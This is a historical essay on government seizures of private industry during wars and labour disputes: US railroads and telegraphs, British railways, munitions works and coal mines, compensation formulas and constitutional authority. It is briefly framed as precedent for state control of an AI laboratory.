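# Wartime and Emergency Seizures of Private Industry as Precedent for AI

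## What it means for a government to seize a business

On April 27, 1944, two soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the head of the American mail-order company Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office because he would not leave. Two days earlier, during a labor dispute, President Franklin Roosevelt had ordered his secretary of commerce to take over the company's Chicago plants. In *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, Waxman and Weitzman (2020) count more than four dozen takeovers of companies in such disputes during the Second World War.

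A government seizes a business when it takes possession and control of it, usually temporarily, while the owners keep legal title. Between 1914 and 1952, the governments of the United States, Britain and other democracies seized railways, telephone systems, mines, factories and, briefly, steel mills. These seizures bear on what a government could lawfully do if it wanted control of an AI laboratory (a company that develops the most capable AI models) and what it would owe the owners.

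### Seizure and other forms of control

Nationalization goes further than seizure because the government becomes the owner, with or without the old owners' consent. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power enterprise of the 1930s, nationalized most of the Tennessee Electric Power Company's generating plants by buying them for about $78 million. This example comes from Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*, which uses the word more loosely to mean any shift of ownership or control. By that definition, President Woodrow Wilson nationalized the railroads in 1917, although the railroad companies still owned them. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing cases because it separates businesses that governments had to give back from those they could keep.

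Requisition is the compulsory taking of particular goods, property or services for public use, in return for payment. In August 1917 Congress let the president requisition food and fuel, so a dealer could lose his coal but keep control of his firm. A compulsory order legally requires a firm to make, supply or prioritize something, but the government does not seize its goods and the owners stay in charge. The main American law of this kind is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Ordinary regulation sets general rules, on prices or safety for instance, and does not require a firm to work for the state.

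The table simplifies, particularly on lawsuits, where a great deal depends on the wording of the statute or order.

| Form of control | Who holds title | Who manages | Who takes profit and loss | Who answers in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Owners | Owners' managers, within general rules | Owners | The company for its conduct; the regulator for the rule |
| Compulsory order | Owners | Owners' managers, who must fill the order | Owners | The company for its conduct; the government for the order |
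| Requisition | Government, if it keeps the thing; owners, if it only uses it | Government, for that thing alone | Government, after paying the owners | The government, over payment |
| Seizure | Owners | Government, often through the existing managers | Depends on the terms; often the government, which pays the owners for the use | The official in charge, over legality; the government, over payment; often still the company, for its older debts |
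| Nationalization | Government | Government or a public corporation | Government | The government or the public corporation |

Seizure is the least uniform of the five, because "government operation" can mean anything from a change in name only to a change of management. When President Harry Truman's administration seized most of the steel mills in 1952, the secretary of commerce told the company presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf as operating managers. Truman's order, which the U.S. Supreme Court printed as an appendix to its opinion, even allowed the companies to keep paying dividends. In January 1918, the War Department took the Liberty Ordnance Company of Bridgeport, Connecticut, and handed the plant to another private firm, the American Can Company. Later that year, it seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson and used the National Operating Corporation, which the federal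 government owned, to run it. Hanna quotes John Ohly, who wrote a government study of the Second World War seizures, as explaining that this arrangement kept the workers outside civil service rules and spared the government the complications of financing a plant directly.

### The grounds for seizure

Democracies have seized firms on four main grounds. One is a failure to coordinate, in which private firms together create a bottleneck that none of them can clear alone. Late in 1917 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, told Congress that the railroads' voluntary efforts could never fix the network. According to Financial History (2024), the commission thought the government could solve the problem either by suspending most antitrust law so that the companies could operate as one, or by taking over the whole system.

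A government may seize a business to keep production going during a labor dispute. The War Department took over Smith & Wesson in September 1918 after the company clashed with the National War Labor Board, the federal body that settled disputes in essential industries. The company had fired workers for breaking contracts that forbade them to join a union, and the dispute was over reinstating them. The government seized Liberty Ordnance because of bad management, after weak finances and other troubles had kept the company from delivering 75-millimeter guns. It seized the telegraph lines in February 1862 for security or secrecy, to make sure that military messages got through and that nobody else read them.

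Real cases mix these grounds. In an appendix to his opinion in the steel case, Justice Felix Frankfurter listed past seizures and gave three reasons for the railroad takeover of 1917: labor difficulties, congestion, and operation that did not serve the war effort. The stated ground is also the government's side of the story. Frankfurter's appendix attributes the failure at Liberty Ordnance to inadequate financing and other difficulties, while Hanna describes a company that was unwilling or unable to produce at a reasonable price. Unwillingness to supply is a different problem from insolvency. A few takings fit none of the four grounds. In December 1917 the War Department took over a carpet company's premises in Lowell, Massachusetts, so that a cartridge maker could use them. The record shows no fault by the carpet company, and the episode is closer to the requisition of a building than to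 the seizure of a business.

### Payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The owner should end up no poorer, and taxpayers as a whole should bear the cost. Compensation is fairly easy to calculate for a load of coal, which has a market price. It is harder to calculate for a business that the government returns after two years, because the government has taken only the use of it, and nobody can observe what the owners would have earned in the meantime.

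Under the Federal Water Power Act of 1920, if the government took over a dam it had licensed, it would owe the owner a reasonable peacetime profit for the time it held the dam, plus the cost of restoring the property to its earlier condition, less the value of any useful improvements the government had made. For the railroads, Congress used a simpler measure, their average operating income over the three years to June 1917.

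Someone also has to decide how much the owner is paid. Under a naval law of March 1917, the president set the amount, and an owner who thought it too low received half of it at once and could sue for the rest. Congress raised the share paid at once to 75 percent in a shipping law that June, and used the same percentage in the Defense Production Act more than thirty years later. An owner could not delay a takeover by disputing the amount.

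Compensation varied widely. Smith & Wesson received 30 percent of what it claimed and did not appeal, while a law professor whom Hanna quotes says most railroads considered their payment fair and even generous. A low award is little proof of underpayment by itself, since claimants have good reason to ask for more than they expect to get. The compensation rules did not cover enemy owners. During the First World War the government seized and sold the American subsidiaries of German companies, including the drugmaker Merck. EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court*, an encyclopedia overview, reports that the Court consistently treated confiscation under the war power as exempt from the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

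Compensation also depends on whether the government had lawful authority for the seizure. In 1952, government lawyers argued that the steel companies didn't need an injunction because, if the seizure proved unlawful, they could recover full compensation in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that its earlier decisions had cast doubt on that right. The owner of a plant seized without authority may therefore have a weaker claim to compensation than the owner of one seized lawfully.

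### Power from a statute and power from office

Congress can grant the power to seize by statute. Frankfurter counted at least 16 such grants between 1916 and 1952. All had limits, such as requiring a state of war, requiring that the owner had first refused to fill an order, or setting a date on which the power lapsed. Congress usually also specified how the owner would be paid.

The other possible source is the presidency. Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in the president, makes him commander in chief, and charges him with seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. Presidents and their lawyers have argued that these clauses together permit a seizure in an emergency even if Congress has passed no law authorizing it. To justify seizing Montgomery Ward, Roosevelt's attorney general, Francis Biddle, relied on a 1943 statute but added, as Waxman and Weitzman describe,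 that the president's constitutional powers in wartime would have sufficed without it.

A statute sets out what the president must show and, in most cases, how the owner can collect payment. When a president instead claims that the power to seize comes with the office, no such terms apply, and a court may reject the claim, as the Supreme Court did in the steel case. Lawyers still use the scale from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case. In EBSCO's summary, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized an act and weakest when the act goes against the will of Congress, with a "zone of twilight" in between.

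The historical support for the broader claim is disputed. Biddle later cited the Smith & Wesson seizure as a precedent for it, arguing that no First World War statute covered the seizure. Frankfurter answered with a letter from the War Department's files, which in his view showed that the officers who took the plant believed they were acting under statute. He added that Wilson had acted, or at least purported to act, under authority from Congress in all eleven of his seizures of industrial facilities. That is good evidence of what officials thought at the time, but it does not settle whether they were right about the statutes.

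### The powers on the books before 1917

Abraham Lincoln's administration first took control of railway and telegraph lines without a statute. In April 1861, bands of southern sympathizers were destroying the links between Washington and the North, so the secretary of war put an officer in charge of the lines between Washington and Annapolis. The secretary cited no legal authority, and Congress ratified the step afterwards.

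On January 31, 1862, Congress authorized President Lincoln to take any or all of the country's railroad and telegraph lines "when in his judgment the public safety may require it". The Adjutant General's Office published the act for the army in *General Orders, No. 10*. Lincoln could place the companies' officers and employees under military control, and in areas of rebellion a court martial could impose the death penalty for interfering with the lines. Three commissioners, confirmed by the Senate, would assess the owners' damages and compensation. Their awards then went to Congress "for their action", so payment depended on a further vote. The power to operate the lines was to last no longer than was needed to suppress the rebellion.

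Lincoln used the power over the telegraph within a month. His *Executive Order* of February 25, 1862, took military possession of every line and forbade unauthorized telegrams about military operations, but disclaimed any intention of interfering with the companies' ordinary affairs. According to the newspaper text that Civil War Notebook's *Seizure of Railroads* (2012) reproduces, his May 25 order took possession of all the railroads in the United States and directed the companies to stand ready to carry troops and munitions "to the exclusion of all other business".

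Formally, the federal government held every railroad in the country until August 1865, but in practice it ran far fewer. Pfeiffer (2011), in *Working Magic with Cornstalks and Beanpoles*, a history drawn from the National Archives, shows that the War Department's agency, the United States Military Railroads, mainly ran lines that the army had captured in areas of combat. When its director, Daniel McCallum, took up his post in February 1862, the government controlled only a seven-mile railroad from Washington to Alexandria. By the end of the war, the agency operated 2,105 miles, much of it in the South, though it also used parts of some lines in Maryland and Pennsylvania. Private companies in the North owned nearly 25,000 miles of track before the war, according to Civil War Months' *The U.S. Military Railroad* (2022).

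The government mostly held the act in reserve as a threat to the northern companies. In September 1863 Secretary of War Edwin Stanton invoked it to send 25,000 men about 1,200 miles to relieve Chattanooga, with help from the transportation departments of the Baltimore & Ohio and the Pennsylvania Railroad. Civil War Months, a popular history site, attributes the railroads' general cooperation to their wish to avoid seizure. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the government was also a paying customer, and the same site says many railroad heads charged it exorbitant fees. After the war the government returned the southern lines to their owners and, as Pfeiffer notes, did not charge them for the large sums it had spent on repairs.

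The 1862 act applied to only one rebellion, but in 1916, with Europe at war and the United States still neutral, Congress passed two laws with no expiry date. The Army Appropriations Act of August 29 let the president, acting through the secretary of war, take and use all or part of any transportation system "in time of war". He could do so even if the owner had not refused or failed to do anything. Wilson relied on this clause when he took the railroads sixteen months later.

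Section 120 of the National Defense Act, of June 3, let the government order army supplies from any plant that already made such goods or that the secretary of war thought could readily be converted to make them. If the owner refused to fill the order or to put it ahead of other work, the president could seize the plant and run it through the army's Ordnance Department. The power applied when war was "imminent" as well as during war. Seizure was the penalty for refusing a compulsory order, a design that Congress used again in the draft laws of 1940 and 1948.

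Frankfurter's appendix gives "fair and just" compensation as the standard under both 1916 laws, but it lists no formula for calculating that compensation and no date or condition for returning a business. Congress was much more specific in 1943, when it required the government to return a plant within sixty days after productive efficiency had recovered. Where a statute left these matters open, officials had to settle them after the takeover, often while bargaining with the owners. The same four questions therefore apply to each later case: why the government stepped in, how it ran the business, how it paid the owners, and how its control ended.

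## Britain takes over railways, munitions works and coal mines, 1914–1921

On August 4, 1914, the day Britain declared war on Germany, the government took control of the country's railways under section 16 of the Regulation of the Forces Act 1871, which let the secretary of state take possession of any railway in an emergency and give orders to its directors and staff. Tarran (2004), in *Britain's Railways and the State, 1908-21*, counts 130 companies under the order, with about 98 percent of the network's mileage. Parliament had written the law for short emergencies, and the government had to renew its powers every week during the seven years that control lasted.

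### Railways run by their own managers

Railway managers had proposed much of the scheme. An 1888 law would only have let the government demand priority for military traffic on each line. In 1911 and 1912 a group of managers led by Frank Ree of the London and North Western Railway pressed for the 1871 act instead, so that the state could run all the lines as a single system. Officials feared unlimited claims for compensation, but Ree reassured them that the companies would pool their net receipts and each take an agreed share.

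When war began, a Railway Executive Committee of ten general managers ran the network. Its formal chairman was the president of the Board of Trade, the minister responsible for commerce and transport, but Herbert Walker of the London and South Western Railway led its work. Staff took their instructions through the same channels as before. In answers recorded in Hansard (1914), the president, Walter Runciman, told Parliament that each company still managed its own line, subject to the committee's orders. He also said that the companies disclaimed liability for losses caused by wartime cuts to services, but that other claims for loss or damage went ahead as usual.

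If the combined net receipts of all the controlled railways fell below those of the same period in 1913, the government paid the difference. This guaranteed the railways an income of roughly £45 million a year. The government did not pay separately to move its troops and supplies, which saved a great deal of accounting. The guarantee was based on a single good year, whereas Congress later used a three-year average for the American railroads.

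At first the government reserved the right to pay the companies less if they had done worse in the first half of 1914 than in the first half of 1913, which they had. Ministers dropped that condition in April 1915, and in return the companies agreed to pay a quarter of the war bonus for most railway workers.

The owners had good reasons to accept. The negotiators assumed a short war, and many people expected trade to collapse. The guarantee protected dividends even if it did, and the return compared well with the 3⅔ percent on the first War Loan, bonds the government sold to the public in November 1914. The companies also kept their claim to full compensation under the 1871 act, and their own managers stayed in charge. Before the war their costs had been growing faster than their revenue, so a fixed income at the 1913 level probably looked better to them than it would have to a growing industry.

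The bargain became worse for the railway companies as the war went on. Costs doubled while the government left freight rates at their 1914 level. Tarran reports that the state paid the companies £95 million up to the end of 1918, about £17 million less than its own traffic would have cost at civilian rates. *The Railway Gazette* put the state's gain at more than £100 million after adjusting rates to match costs. London and South Western ordinary stock fell from 112 in July 1914 to 84½ at the end of 1917, while shares in the shipping line Cunard rose from 29 shillings and sixpence to 81 shillings and threepence. Shipowners had made large profits before the government restrained them in 1917, but the railways had no chance to do so because they were the first industry put under control.

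### Controlled establishments

For most other industries the government moved more slowly. Gray, an American historian who finished his study of British wartime control in December 1917, describes ten months of tentative measures followed by nearly a year and a half of determined regulation. The change came with the "Shell Scandal" of spring 1915. According to Historic England, the army was short of shells, and too many of its shells failed to explode. The government created a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George, and on July 2 Parliament passed the Munitions of War Act.

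Under the act, the minister could declare any works that made munitions a "controlled establishment" if he thought this would help win the war. He did not have to show that the owner had refused an order or managed the works badly. Under the clause in Hansard (1915), any profit above a set limit went to the Exchequer, the government's main account. The owner went on managing the works, so control was much milder than seizure, though it went well beyond a compulsory order.

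The profit limit was one-fifth above the firm's average net profit in the last two comparable periods before the war, according to the profit clause in Hansard (1915). A firm that had averaged £10,000 a year could keep £12,000. If the average gave an unfair comparison, the owner could ask for a different standard. Hansard (1915) also records Christopher Addison, then a junior minister, telling an MP that the ministry's rules made allowances for new plant and for the loss of future trade, both of which would have mattered to an owner who had built a shell shop with no peacetime use.

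Workers gave up more. *Employers and Workmen* (Fyfe 1917), by a Glasgow judge who chaired the tribunals under the act, explained the new rules to employers and union officials. The act banned strikes and lockouts in munitions work and sent disputes to compulsory arbitration. In a controlled establishment, it also suspended any custom that tended to restrict output or employment, even if the employer had agreed to it in a contract. An appeal tribunal applied the same rule to agreements not to join a union, so employers lost some customs too. In exchange, the government promised the unions that their old practices would return after the war, and anyone who broke that promise risked a fine of up to £50.

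The leaving certificate tied workers to their jobs. An employer could not hire anyone who had done munitions work in a covered establishment during the previous six weeks unless the worker had a certificate of release from his last employer or from a munitions tribunal. A man who quit without a certificate could therefore be out of munitions work for six weeks. An MP had proposed the six-week period to stop workers from evading the rule by taking another job for a week or two, and Lloyd George accepted it at once (Hansard, 1915). The revised clause kept the same period (Hansard, 1916).

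The rules soon covered much more than gun factories. Parliament widened the definition of munitions work in 1916, and tribunals applied it to the repair of railway locomotives and of a colliery's coal wagons. Fyfe reports that one judge thought there was "hardly anything on the earth, in the air, or in the waters" that could not serve in war. According to Gale, which publishes the ministry's archive, more than 15,000 firms did munitions work, and a third of them were controlled establishments.

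### National factories

The ministry also built its own factories. According to Grace's Guide's *Ministry of Munitions*, it had 73 new sites by the end of December 1915 and over 200 national factories by the end of the war, including some private works it had nationalized. Walter Layton, the ministry's director of statistics, wrote in 1919 that the National Projectile Factories, built only to make shells, produced no results until the summer of 1916.

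Much of the early increase in output therefore came from private firms filling older orders. The National Archives quotes Major-General Sir Stanley von Donop, whom the ministry had displaced as head of munitions supply, as saying that shell supply reached 1.2 million in October 1915 without a single round from the ministry's orders. Von Donop had a reputation to defend, but his dates broadly agree with Layton's.

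Von Donop did not mention that contractors had delivered far fewer shells than they had promised the War Office, partly because one firm had spare shell cases while another was waiting for them. Glyn West, a ministry official with ties to the arms maker Armstrong-Whitworth, moved parts to the firms closest to finishing an order. Another department raised hand-grenade output to 800,000 a week by November 1915. By late 1916 Britain could make as many 18-pounder shells in three weeks as it had made in the whole of 1914. Coordination brought results within months, while the new factories needed about a year.

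### The coal mines

The ban on strikes failed in the coal industry. In July 1915 the government extended the Munitions Act by royal proclamation to a dispute in the South Wales coalfield, which made a strike there illegal. Strikes nevertheless continued across the country throughout the war, according to UK Parliament's *Munitions of War Act 1915*. The Spectator (1916) reported that by November 1916 the South Wales miners wanted a 15 percent raise and the owners wanted to cut wages by 10 percent.

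The government instead took over the mines under a new regulation, which let the Board of Trade take possession of coal mines in any area, or everywhere, so far as it thought national safety required this. Hansard (1916) records that Runciman announced the order for South Wales on November 30, and it took effect the next day. Owners and managers became, in effect, the board's servants. Neither side in the dispute had expected the takeover. Miners' leaders had been in talks at the Board of Trade on November 29 and, according to The Colliery Guardian's *Notes from the Coal Fields* (1916), learned of it only from a circular to the owners. They resented that, although by December 4 MPs were already discussing the 15 percent the miners had won.

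The government had not settled what the owners would receive. A minister asked about compensation on December 4 had nothing to add (Hansard, 1916), and on December 20 another still could not describe the financial terms. In February 1917 the government nevertheless extended control to every coal mine in the country from March 1. *Control of Coal Mines* (Gisborne Times, 1917), a wire report, said that owners would be guaranteed their pre-war dividends and that Guy Calthrop, a railway manager, would become controller of coal mines. Soon afterwards, however, the chairman of one Welsh company told shareholders that uncertainty about control had lowered the value of colliery shares, in some cases substantially.

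The terms Parliament approved in 1918 used pre-war profits as a standard. An owner whose mine earned more kept the standard plus 5 percent of the excess. If it earned less, he received enough to bring his profits up to the standard, minus a deduction if output had fallen. An act of 1920 pooled the profits of all the mines and redistributed them. According to the secretary for mines in Hansard (1934), each owner then received only his pre-war standard, adjusted for changes in capital. Since he no longer kept any of the excess, he had little financial reason to cut costs or raise output.

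### Decontrol

When the war ended, many people expected the state to keep both industries. Lloyd George, by then prime minister, had told union leaders in March 1918 that he sympathized with their aim of nationalization. In February 1919 Parliament set up a commission on the coal industry under a judge, Sir John Sankey, with members from both sides of the industry and outside experts such as the economic historian R. H. Tawney. The commission examined wages, hours and ownership. It split on ownership, with Sankey and the labor members favoring nationalization and the coal owners' representatives opposing it.

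That division made it easier for the government to do nothing. Lloyd George also consulted 17 or 18 MPs at a dinner in July 1919. According to cabinet minutes that Tarran cites, all but one opposed nationalizing the mines, though all favored nationalizing the railways. The government nationalized neither the mines nor the railways.

The government abruptly gave up control of the coal mines on March 31, 1921. The post-war boom was over, and its guarantee of the owners' profits threatened to become expensive for taxpayers. The owners, back in charge of a shrinking trade, demanded large wage cuts and locked the miners out when they refused. The railway and transport unions, which were allied with the miners, called off a strike in their support on what the labor movement remembered as Black Friday. The miners eventually went back to work on lower pay.

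The government took longer to return the railways, but did so in a more orderly way. In 1916 Runciman had promised to continue the guarantee for two years after the war, and in 1919 a new Ministry of Transport under Sir Eric Geddes, a former railway manager, took responsibility for the railways. In 1920 Geddes proposed merging the companies into a few regional groups, putting workers on their boards and giving ministers wide powers over investment. The companies accepted that they could not return to the arrangements of 1914, but they objected to the state controlling them without funding them. Their managers compared the government to a tenant who had occupied a house with a business attached and now had to return both in good order.

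Both sides had reasons to settle. The companies could have sued for full compensation under the 1871 act, but that would have meant years in court while trade was getting worse. Geddes had a deadline, and the railways were about to exceed his budget by some £20 million. He offered £60 million to settle all the wartime claims and made the money conditional on the mergers. In May 1921 the companies' association voted 25 to 9 not to oppose the bill, provided it was amended and the payment was satisfactory. The companies and the unions had already agreed to drop worker directors in return for permanent wage boards.

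The Railways Act received royal assent on August 19, 1921. Irish Statute Book's *Railways Act, 1921* (1921) lists "the discharge of liabilities arising in connection with the possession of Railways" among its purposes. By 1923 four private companies had replaced more than a hundred, so shareholders got their property back in companies that many had not chosen to join. A tribunal set charges with the aim of restoring the net revenue of 1913, but did not guarantee it.

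### The argument over the results

The case for control is strong on wartime output. By the end of the war the railways carried more passengers and freight than in 1913, even though they had sent some 700 locomotives and over 30,000 wagons abroad and released about 30 percent of their workers for military service. The historian Susan Armitage considered the 1914 financial agreement an admirable solution for a brief emergency, and Tarran broadly agrees.

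Unified management deserves only part of the credit. Britain entered the war with many alternative routes and more rolling stock than the other powers. Wagon pooling covered 300,000 open wagons but left out more than a million others, and even the pooled wagons could not go everywhere, because lines differed in the height and width of trains they could take. The best estimate in 1918 was that unified working had saved £10 million, while wartime wage increases cost about £45 million a year.

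Government control did some damage to the railways, more through frozen freight rates than through the committee of managers. The freeze was a political choice, because an increase would have needed new legislation and traders in Parliament would have fought it. A government could take over a railway without freezing its rates. Companies also turned their workshops over to munitions and put off maintenance, mostly because they lacked men and materials. Tarran calls the effects disastrous, since most companies could no longer pay their way when peace came. But the railways were already struggling before 1914, and motor transport would have taken some of their traffic under any owner.

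Historians also disagree about the Railways Act. Armitage thought it fell just short of outstanding, while Derek Aldcroft thought it merely tidied up the industry and left it unfit to compete with road transport. Tarran rates it a success at ending government control and roughly neutral as a reform. That seems fair, because the companies could operate without a subsidy by 1923, but the mergers left much of their traffic on competing routes, so the savings Geddes had promised were always doubtful.

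Coal is the stronger evidence against the way Britain gave up control. Writing during the Second World War, when the government was again running much of industry, Tawney argued that the government could have used its powers after the first war to ease the move to peace. More time alone would not have been enough, since the mines stayed under control for more than two years after the armistice. The railway companies and unions had agreed on how to bargain over wages before the state withdrew, but in coal the fight over wage bargaining began the day control ended.

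## The US government takes over and runs the railroads, 1917–1918

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the Army Appropriations Act of 1916 already allowed President Wilson to take over the railroads, but he left them to their owners for almost nine months. In a December statement, published in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919), he explained that trying private management first had seemed more in keeping with American institutions. He said that every other great power in the war had by then taken similar control.

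### Why private coordination failed

The railroads were congested even before the United States entered the war. European governments had ordered huge quantities of American goods, most of which passed through a few Atlantic ports. Trains arrived faster than ships could load, so the freight sat in the cars. According to EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime*, cars held up in the East could not go back for new loads, and shippers in the West and South ran short of them.

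Soon after the declaration of war, railroad executives set up the Railroads' War Board, a committee of five volunteers led by Fairfax Harrison of the Southern Railway, to run the network as much like a single system as possible. The board sent empty cars to the busiest areas, stopped shipments to the most crowded ones and insisted on full loads. Figures from Financial History on the car shortage, meaning the number of empty cars that shippers wanted and the railroads could not supply, show that these measures helped at first but the gains did not last.

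| 1917 | Loaded cars held up in the East | National car shortage |
|---|---|---|
| February | more than 145,000 | 145,000 |
| July | 60,000 | 33,000 |
| Early November | more than 180,000 | more than 148,000 |

Government departments caused part of the relapse by tagging their own freight as priority. According to Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*, as much as 85 percent of the freight in some regions had priority status. Tags that common did not help yard managers decide which train to send first. Almost nobody matched train schedules to ships' sailing dates either.

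Private shippers made things worse. They rushed goods to the coast whether or not a ship was waiting, and some speculators kept their goods in the cars until prices rose. As the shortage of cars grew, some shippers held on to empty ones because they feared they would not get more later. A single railroad could do little about this, because a customer it turned away could use another line.

The companies also had a financial reason not to cooperate fully, because a railroad that gave up traffic to a rival with a better route lost the revenue. British companies had solved this problem by pooling their receipts, but American law prohibited pooling. The board asked Attorney General Thomas Gregory to assure it that he would not prosecute, but he refused while the law stood. Wilson said that several railroads had already lost money by following the board's orders, and that the board had no power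 to compensate them.

The companies also had little money to spare. The Interstate Commerce Commission had controlled their maximum rates since 1906 and had turned down a request for an increase, while wages and prices kept rising. By late 1915, bankrupt companies owned about a sixth of the country's track. Railroads that wanted to borrow for new equipment now had to compete with the government's war loans. The draft also took about 70,000 rail workers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Railroad War Board*.

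In late November the board ordered the railroads to pool their locomotives, freight cars, terminals and track rights east of Chicago. A week later the commission told Congress that voluntary measures could not succeed. By the end of the year, Railway Age reports, the board and railroad managers in general were asking the government to run the railroads as one system.

### The proclamation and the Federal Control Act

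Wilson issued his proclamation on December 26, 1917. He took possession of the railroads through Secretary of War Newton Baker at noon on December 28, though for accounting purposes control began at midnight on December 31. The order covered terminals, sleeping cars, warehouses, grain elevators, the railroads' telegraph and telephone lines, and the coastal and inland shipping lines they controlled. It left out street railways and the electric lines between towns.

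The proclamation changed little on the first day. Directors, officers and employees were to keep running the railroads in their companies' names until the new director general of railroads ordered otherwise. State and federal regulations stayed in force, but his orders overrode them. Creditors could still sue a railroad but needed his consent to seize property it used in its business.

Wilson gave the post to William G. McAdoo, his secretary of the treasury and son-in-law, who kept his Treasury job. The railroads and the government were both borrowing heavily, and Wilson thought one man in charge of the railroads and the Treasury could keep their borrowing from conflicting.

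McAdoo ran the railroads for almost three months before Congress gave him money to do it. The Federal Control Act of March 21, 1918 (U.S. Congress, 1918) provided a revolving fund of $500 million and set the terms on which the government held the lines. McAdoo (1918) wrote in *Report to the President* that all plans had been tentative until then.

Congress required the government to return the railroads within 21 months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty, though he could return all of them sooner. Each line had to be in substantially as good repair, and have substantially as complete equipment, as when the government took it over. In a closing section, Congress described the act as emergency legislation that did not commit the country to any future policy on owning or regulating railroads.

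Until July 1, 1918, the president could also release individual lines he did not need. After that date, he needed the owner's agreement unless he returned the whole network. This mattered to small companies because a released line lost its right to compensation and then had to survive beside a national system that could send traffic elsewhere. Congress gave some protection to independent railroads that connected with seized lines or had competed with them, by treating these independents as if they too were under federal control.

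Under the act, railroads remained subject to existing law except where it conflicted with the act itself, with other federal-control laws or with the president's orders. Financial History therefore goes too far in saying that the act suspended all the antitrust and anti-pooling laws. Pending antitrust cases went ahead, although a court could delay enforcing its judgment if the government asked. An injured passenger could still sue the railroad company, which could not defend itself by claiming to be an arm of the federal government.

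### The standard return

The owners' payment, based on the three years to June 1917, became known as the standard return. The Interstate Commerce Commission calculated it for each railroad:

Standard return = (income in year 1 + income in year 2 + income in year 3) ÷ 3

A railroad's operating income is roughly what it has left from revenue after running costs and ordinary taxes, before paying interest or dividends.

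Suppose a line had operating incomes of $9 million, $12 million and $15 million in those years. Its standard return would be $12 million a year. If it earned $7 million in a year of federal control, the Treasury would pay the other $5 million. If it earned $14 million, the government would keep the extra $2 million. The owners would receive $12 million in both cases and would pay their interest, dividends and federal war taxes out of it.

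The formula protected owners from a bad year, but it paid a growing railroad less than its latest income. The line in the example was earning $15 million by the third year, $3 million more than its average. The president could agree on a different amount if conditions in the base period had been so exceptional that the average would be plainly unfair. The act's examples included a railroad that had been in receivership and one that had recently spent heavily on improvements that had not yet raised its income.

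A company that rejected the average could take its claim to a board of three referees chosen by the commission and, if that failed, to the Court of Claims. Meanwhile, the president could pay it up to 90 percent of the estimated compensation. If the company had received too much, it had to repay the difference with 6 percent interest.

The guarantee came with restrictions on the owners. A company needed the president's approval to issue bonds or stock, or to pay dividends above its regular rate in the three base years. The president could also order a company to build new track or buy equipment, lend it the money from the revolving fund, and charge interest. The company's yearly compensation then rose by a reasonable percentage of the cost. A railroad could therefore end the war owing money for improvements it would not have chosen, although it could claim for any loss they caused.

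The detailed contracts took much longer to write than the formula. In September 1918 McAdoo was still negotiating them with the companies' lawyers, and he blamed neither side for the delay. Meanwhile, the government had become an important lender to the companies whose lines it was holding. By July 31 McAdoo had advanced them about $204 million to pay dividends, debts and other bills. Almost $44 million of that went to the New York, New Haven & Hartford, which had the same amount of debt coming due.

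### Who ran the system

The government did not have the staff to direct some two million railroad workers, so McAdoo relied on the people who already managed them. He set up the United States Railroad Administration with a small headquarters and divided the network into seven regions, each under a regional director. The directors oversaw federal managers for the larger lines, general managers for the smaller ones, and terminal managers, who each controlled all the terminals in an important port or junction city.

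The regional directors were all experienced railroad executives. Hale Holden, for instance, had been president of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy and a member of the War Board. His region included his old railroad and several of its neighbors, among them the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe.

In Britain the general managers who ran the wartime network had kept their company positions, but McAdoo required his regional directors and managers to give up any post as an officer or director of a railroad company, quoting the biblical line that "no man can serve two masters". Many executives joined the government payroll, while others stayed with their companies to look after the interests of shareholders and creditors. McAdoo told those who stayed that they had no part in running the trains.

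This arrangement gave each manager one employer and left someone else free to bargain for the owners. Some conflicts of interest remained, since a manager who expected to return to his old company after the war had a reason to treat it well.

McAdoo overstated some of the savings. He reported that 2,325 officers had earned $5,000 a year or more under private control and that 1,925 now did the same work, a reduction of 400. But his own table lists another 136 officials in the regional and central offices, so the reduction was 264. His figure for the salary saving, about $4.6 million a year, does include those offices. He also counted a saving of about $1.5 million in legal costs, but part of it came from moving lawyers onto the companies' own payrolls, which shifted the cost from the government to the companies.

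The best-paid executives took large pay cuts. Private railroads had paid as much as $100,000 a year, while the government's regional directors received between $40,000 and $50,000. McAdoo, who took no salary as director general, thought the top jobs still had to pay well enough to make younger managers want to stay.

### Running competing lines as one railroad

The standard return removed the War Board's main financial obstacle. Since an owner's income no longer depended on how much traffic his line carried, McAdoo could send freight by whatever route suited the whole system. He moved fast traffic between Chicago and the East onto lines farther north, which left the Pennsylvania and the Baltimore & Ohio freer to handle the enormous local traffic around Pittsburgh. Railroads could also ignore the route a shipper had asked for if another was faster. The new route from the oil fields at Casper,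 Wyoming, to Montana and Washington State was 880 miles shorter than the old one.

The administration pooled the railroads' freight cars and ended the daily rental they had charged for each other's cars. In Chicago, it reorganized the use of terminals, stations and switching yards that belonged to 40 railroads. In New York, the Baltimore & Ohio's through trains began to use the Pennsylvania's station in Manhattan. Before then, passengers to Washington had to cross the river by ferry to catch a Baltimore & Ohio train, and most had preferred the Pennsylvania.

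Because the railroads no longer competed with one another, they stopped advertising for traffic and closed many of their sales offices. McAdoo estimated the saving at $23.6 million. The railroads also cut duplicate passenger trains, including some that had left the same city at the same hour for the same destination. This eliminated 21 million train-miles a year in the West and over 26 million in the Eastern region. The cuts freed locomotives and track for freight, but passengers had fewer trains and complained of crowding.

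McAdoo's port survey of October 1918, held by the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library as *Railroad Adminstration Survey Report* (1918), describes a permit system for dealing with freight waiting at the ports. The recipient of a shipment applied for a permit at the destination station and had to show that he could unload the freight promptly. The station agent could advise against the permit if his yard was full. A committee with a member from every line serving the ports then reviewed the application. A railroad would supply a car only after the permit reached the shipper.

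The joint committee was crucial because it allowed all the railroads to refuse shipments from a merchant who left his goods in one railroad's cars. Previously, he could send his next shipment by another line. US government war freight did not need permits. To manage competing demands for priority, the War and Navy Departments and the main civilian war agencies each appointed a former railroad traffic manager to arrange their shipments, and another committee decided which port each export should use.

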